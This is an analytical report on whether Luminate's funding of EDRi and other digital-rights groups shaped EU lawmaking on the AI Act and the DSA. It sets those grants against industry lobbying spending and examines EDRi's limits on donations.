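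Naranjo and Day identify one of the campaigners' demands that largely succeeded. If a system appears to be high-risk but the company decides it is not, the original Act requires the company to record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but lawmakers mostly kept it. Naranjo and Day offer no evidence that the campaign was the reason.

Lawmakers also kept the list of bans and added AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of people. The bans, for which EDRi claims most credit, have therefore lasted better than the duties it later claimed credit for.

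People disagree about how serious the other changes are. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls them "more cosmetic than real" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Industry pressure and late technical standards both contributed to the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems had missed two deadlines. But the 16-month delay is a real loss of protection for someone whom a hiring system rejects unfairly in 2027.

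The data-protection part of the package has moved more slowly. The Parliament was only beginning to discuss it seriously when Naranjo and Day wrote in spring 2026.

### Did Luminate's money make the work possible?

Luminate's money probably made EDRi's campaigns larger, but EDRi would have existed without it. Luminate supplied a fifth of EDRi's income in 2021. Other donors and members provided about €1.09 million, only slightly less than EDRi's entire income the year before. Losing a fifth of its budget would have hurt, since a coalition of 65 organisations needs staff. But EDRi could have put the AI Act first and cut other work, or found another donor.

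The coalition was also much wider than EDRi. According to Statewatch, ten organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum, drafted the November 2021 statement. The AI Act is not the stated purpose of any known Luminate grant to these groups.

The LinkedIn complaint has a slightly closer connection to Luminate, which was funding EDRi at the time and had also given Bits of Freedom a grant. But that grant was for court cases, and the complaint went to the Commission.

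### Did Luminate choose the positions?

There is no direct evidence that Luminate shaped these groups' positions, and on the AI Act there is some reason to doubt that it did. Luminate is so focused on social-media platforms that it would presumably have pushed EDRi to campaign on recommendation algorithms, yet EDRi's biggest AI campaign was about facial recognition. The coalition also divided up the drafting of its amendments, with Access Now, EDRi and the European Disability Forum leading on emotion recognition, for example, so one donor to one member would have had trouble controlling the result.

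Luminate's influence on the DSA campaign is harder to judge, because Luminate and EDRi both wanted to curb tracking and targeting. Luminate may have influenced EDRi's priorities, or it may have funded a group that already agreed with it. Funding a like-minded group would not mean that Luminate told EDRi what to say, but it would still affect public debate, because groups whose views attract a wealthy donor can hire more people than groups without one.

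Grant agreements, progress reports and correspondence between the two could help settle this. Better evidence of influence on the laws themselves would have to come from the officials and MEPs who wrote them, ideally through interviews by independent researchers. EDRi has commissioned outside evaluators to review its strategy and its 20 years of advocacy, but a review commissioned by the organisation under review is not a full substitute for independent research.

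## Is foundation-funded advocacy a counterweight to industry or undue influence?

Luminate's grants to digital-rights groups offset a little of the industry's advantage in Brussels, where digital companies and their associations declare about €151 million a year for lobbying. Luminate could still have undue influence, because even a small donor can help decide which campaigners can afford staff. The complaint that the groups depend on Luminate's money is better founded than the suspicion that Luminate tells them what to say. EDRi limits what it takes from any one company but sets no limit for foundations, and in 2021 Luminate gave it more than three times its limit for a company.

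### The case against foundation money

Roslyn Fuller, who runs a pro-democracy group, makes the most detailed criticism that names Luminate. In *The billionaire takeover of civil society*, Fuller (2021) argues that small groups funded by their members are rare, and that groups with rich backers make their ideas look far more popular than they are. Fuller had built a database of funders while looking for grants, and used Pierre Omidyar as the example but claimed no special grudge against him.

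Fuller objects partly because donors give to funds, which give to other funds, until a reader can't tell that two groups have the same backer. In one article, an analyst at Data & Society, a research institute that Luminate funded, advised journalists to follow the verification methods of First Draft News. First Draft had received money from the Democracy Fund, another Omidyar organisation, and the article didn't mention the connection.

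Most of Fuller's examples are American, but the argument about popular support applies quite well to Brussels. In 2025 EDRi received €47,445 from individual supporters and €121,124 in fees from members and observers, together about 7% of its income. Luminate was only its eleventh-largest foundation donor that year but gave more than all individual supporters combined.

Joint letters can also make it hard to tell how many independent groups agree. The November 2021 statement on the AI Act had about 115 signatories, but the groups in the coalition overlap. Access Now is a member of EDRi, and some campaigners share a funder, such as the European AI & Society Fund. The number of signatories with a common donor is unconfirmed, but a politician who simply counts signatories will probably overestimate the independent support.

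Groups with the same donor may sign the same letter because they agree with it. Companies also organise letters backed by people and groups with ties to them. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in 2024, and at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, took its money or had a close partnership with it. This example is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to campaigners' letters, but it doesn't make those letters a better measure of public opinion.

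The European AI & Society Fund pools its partners' money but publishes their names, so the charge that pooled funds hide their donors is only partly right. Pooling can protect a grantee, because the money comes through a committee of foundations and no single donor can easily threaten to withdraw it.

Some people who support the campaigners also worry about foreign money. In *Europe’s Digital Sovereignty Has a Funding Gap*, Scott and Woods (2026) point out that the EU needs outside groups to supply evidence for enforcing its digital rules, yet leaves much of their funding to Americans, and they want the EU to invest more. But in *EU’s Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society*, Scott (2026) warns that proposed cuts in the EU's next seven-year budget threaten such groups. More public money would also invite the objection that the EU was paying people to lobby it.

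### Who names Luminate?

Few of the attacks on European digital-rights groups mention Luminate. InfluenceWatch does, calling Pierre Omidyar a "left-wing billionaire" and Luminate a "tech advocacy group", but the only grantee in its profile is the Global Disinformation Index, a London organisation that tracks disinformation on news sites. The profile doesn't cover EDRi or the AI Act.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that opposes what it calls the censorship industry, criticizes US government funding instead. *‘Civil Society’ Takes Credit For Role in $140M EU Fine Against X* counts $15.4 million in US government money to 23 groups that it connects with the making or enforcement of the DSA, and doesn't mention Luminate. The group objects that American taxpayers paid for restrictions on American speech, which can't apply to a private fortune. President Trump has since cut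 off the government funding.

In *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), US House Judiciary Committee staff describe the DSA as the culmination of a ten-year European campaign to control online speech. They count more than 90 meetings of platforms, regulators and "censorious civil society organizations" between late 2022 and 2024, held under an EU code on disinformation.

Bits of Freedom, which has had a Luminate grant, is one of the groups that the committee's staff call censorious. In *Our reaction to US pressure on the Digital Services Act* (2026), Bits of Freedom says the committee's only explanation for the label was that the group had attended a round table held by the Dutch regulator before an election. The stated complaint was therefore not about the group's funding. EDRi (2026) also condemned the committee's account as a false description of ordinary, democratic policymaking.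 Neither group discussed its funders in its reply.

In December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on five Europeans: the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four people from campaign groups. A speaker from EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation, said that those banned included leaders of the Global Disinformation Index. At least one Luminate-funded organisation has therefore had leaders banned, though nothing suggests that Luminate's funding was the reason.

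No known statement by the main industry associations criticises Luminate by name. Early in 2026, the Business and Human Rights Centre asked them to respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's allegations about their lobbying. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, declined to comment. DigitalEurope (2026) objected to the "Big Tech" label, saying that its members are 43 national associations and 120 companies, each with one vote. IAB Europe defended its position on advertising in *Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) Europe responded* (2026). Neither association mentioned the funding of campaign groups, but this is weak evidence that they have no objection to it, because the Centre had asked about their own conduct.

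The closest thing to an industry case against Omidyar money comes from the United States, and it concerns state laws and Luminate's sister organisation, Omidyar Network. In Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry coalition Chamber of Progress, accuses Omidyar Network of funding several organisations to create "an echo chamber". Anamitra Deb of the network replies that its grants are "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend. But Deb also calls the number of bills signed "a very immediate metric of success", so the network clearly hopes to change legislation.

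Both sides say that donors don't control the groups they fund. A spokeswoman for Omidyar Network told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that the network supports groups that share its vision but doesn't direct them. Chamber of Progress (2026) says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Either claim may be true, but it would be inconsistent to believe one and dismiss the other without looking at how each organization makes decisions.

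### How much does the industry spend?

Funders present their grants as a way to make the contest with industry less unequal. When the European AI & Society Fund announced Luminate's $1 million, it argued that AI should benefit people and "not only companies and their shareholders", and that this would require well-resourced civil-society experts. In its *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026), the fund tells foundations that their work isn't finished, because the EU is now weakening the rules it passed.

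The usual evidence for the imbalance comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which add up the lobbying spending that companies and trade associations declare in the EU Transparency Register. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) gives their totals for the digital industry as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The latest total covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation*, 2025). Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple declared €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025).

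In 2026 the two groups published a figure of €73 million for technology. It covers only the 23 biggest spenders, all of which declare at least €1 million, so it doesn't mean spending had halved. Those 23 declared 58% more than in 2020.

Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, so they have an interest in reporting large lobbying totals. It is unconfirmed whether Luminate has funded either. If it has, the digital-rights groups it funds would share a donor with an organisation that measures their opponents' lobbying, which is Fuller's complaint. The underlying figures, however, are public and come from the companies themselves.

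Those figures contain many mistakes. When the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the corrections across all industries added €2.45 million and removed about €45 million, through reductions and deleted entries. LobbyControl nevertheless emphasises companies that declare too little, and has some good examples, such as a biogas association whose payments to outside lobbyists exceed its declared lobbying budget. The 2026 analysis leaves out 16 implausibly large entries and uses the bottom of each spending range, so it is probably more reliable.

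The register has no comparable total for campaigners, because they declare their whole budgets. According to its accounts, EDRi spent €2.39 million in 2025, about a quarter of what Meta declares for lobbying. Only €670,410 of that went on advocacy, and €559,073 on campaigns and communications. Meta's lobbying budget was about 15 times EDRi's spending on advocacy, and about 8 times its spending on advocacy, campaigns and communications combined.

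Comparing EDRi alone with the whole €151 million would exaggerate the gap, because EDRi was one campaigner among many and the industry total covers every digital subject from telecoms to consumer law. Companies also disagree with one another. Nobody can work out from these figures what each side spent on the AI Act or the DSA.

Companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' private offices in 2025, business associations 29% and non-governmental organisations 16%, according to an analysis by the news service Table.Media cited by LobbyControl. Non-governmental organisations had 22% under the previous Commission, which proposed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The 138 participants at five workshops the Commission held while preparing the Digital Omnibus included 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations.

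The claim that campaigners face a much larger and better-connected industry is therefore well supported. That is a good reason to fund them, but it doesn't show that the groups a foundation picks speak for the public. Nor does Luminate's funding of EDRi give a poorer group with different views a better chance of being heard.

### EDRi's limits on donors

Vodafone Germany gave EDRi €250,000 in 2025, which was equal to 11.6% of EDRi's 2024 income and well over EDRi's 7.5% limit for a single corporate donation.

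EDRi may not have broken its rules, because its full policy lets the board approve larger sums case by case. Whether the board approved this one is unconfirmed. EDRi's funding page leaves out the exception, so a reader would reasonably think the limit was absolute, and EDRi could easily correct that. Companies supplied 17% of EDRi's income, well within its other limit, which caps all corporate money at 30% of the budget. EDRi also named Vodafone as the donor and published the amount.

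The policy has no limit for foundations, but the table applies the 7.5% formula to Luminate for the years in which EDRi's accounts give both figures.

| Year | 7.5% of previous year's income | From Luminate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €69,457 | €222,294 |
| 2021 | €84,874 | €281,544 |
| 2022 | €102,804 | €201,987 |
| 2025 | €161,146 | €71,305 |

Luminate would have exceeded the limit in each of the three years when the DSA was being prepared or negotiated. By 2025 Luminate was well below the limit, but three other foundation donors would have exceeded it: the Network of European Foundations, Aspiration and Stiftung Mercator.

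The usual reason for treating companies more strictly than foundations is that companies stand to gain or lose from a law. This is sensible, but foundations can have financial interests too. Luminate Foundation has held shares in eBay, an online marketplace covered by the DSA. Omidyar Network, with two other foundations, bought nearly 50,000 shares in the AI company Anthropic. There is no sign that these holdings affected any grant in Europe, and Luminate's support for tougher platform rules hardly looks like an attempt to protect eBay. Foundations also have aims of their own, and Luminate is open about wanting to change how social-media companies do business.

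EDRi isn't unusual in this. epicenter.works' *Fundraising Policy* records that the Austrian group set the same 30% and 7.5% limits in 2015, also only for company money. A model policy from Liberties instead requires a board to approve any donation above €100,000. Under that rule, EDRi's board would have had to vote on Luminate's money in every year from 2019 to 2024 for which the figure is known. A vote would make the board decide whether to accept the dependence, though it wouldn't remove it. For EDRi this seems more practical than a 7.5% cap on foundations, which could force it to turn down money that it has no obvious way to replace.

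### How donors shape what groups ask for

A donor can influence a group without giving it orders. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used its grants in the 1920s to move the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, from its priority of fighting racist violence towards education. The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes this and gives more weight to the strategy of the NAACP's own leaders. Even with the archives open, historians can't easily tell whether the grants changed the NAACP's plans or supported plans it already had.

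EDRi's grants to its own members show a milder version of the problem. In 2025 it gave eight members over €100,000 for work on platform accountability, with money from Stiftung Mercator and the pooled fund Civitates. It also received 14 applications for help with running costs and internal development, and gave six members between €6,000 and €10,000 each from its own funds. EDRi may well have proposed the platform work itself, but far more money was available for a subject that foundations wanted to support than for small organisations' running costs and internal development.

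EDRi has some protection against this. Its members adopt its strategy at a general assembly, and three quarters of members and affiliates commented on the draft of the current strategy. By the end of 2025, its operating reserve could cover 4.3 months of operations. Luminate's contribution that year would have covered about 11 days. EDRi could now turn down Luminate's money without much difficulty, which would have been far harder in 2021.
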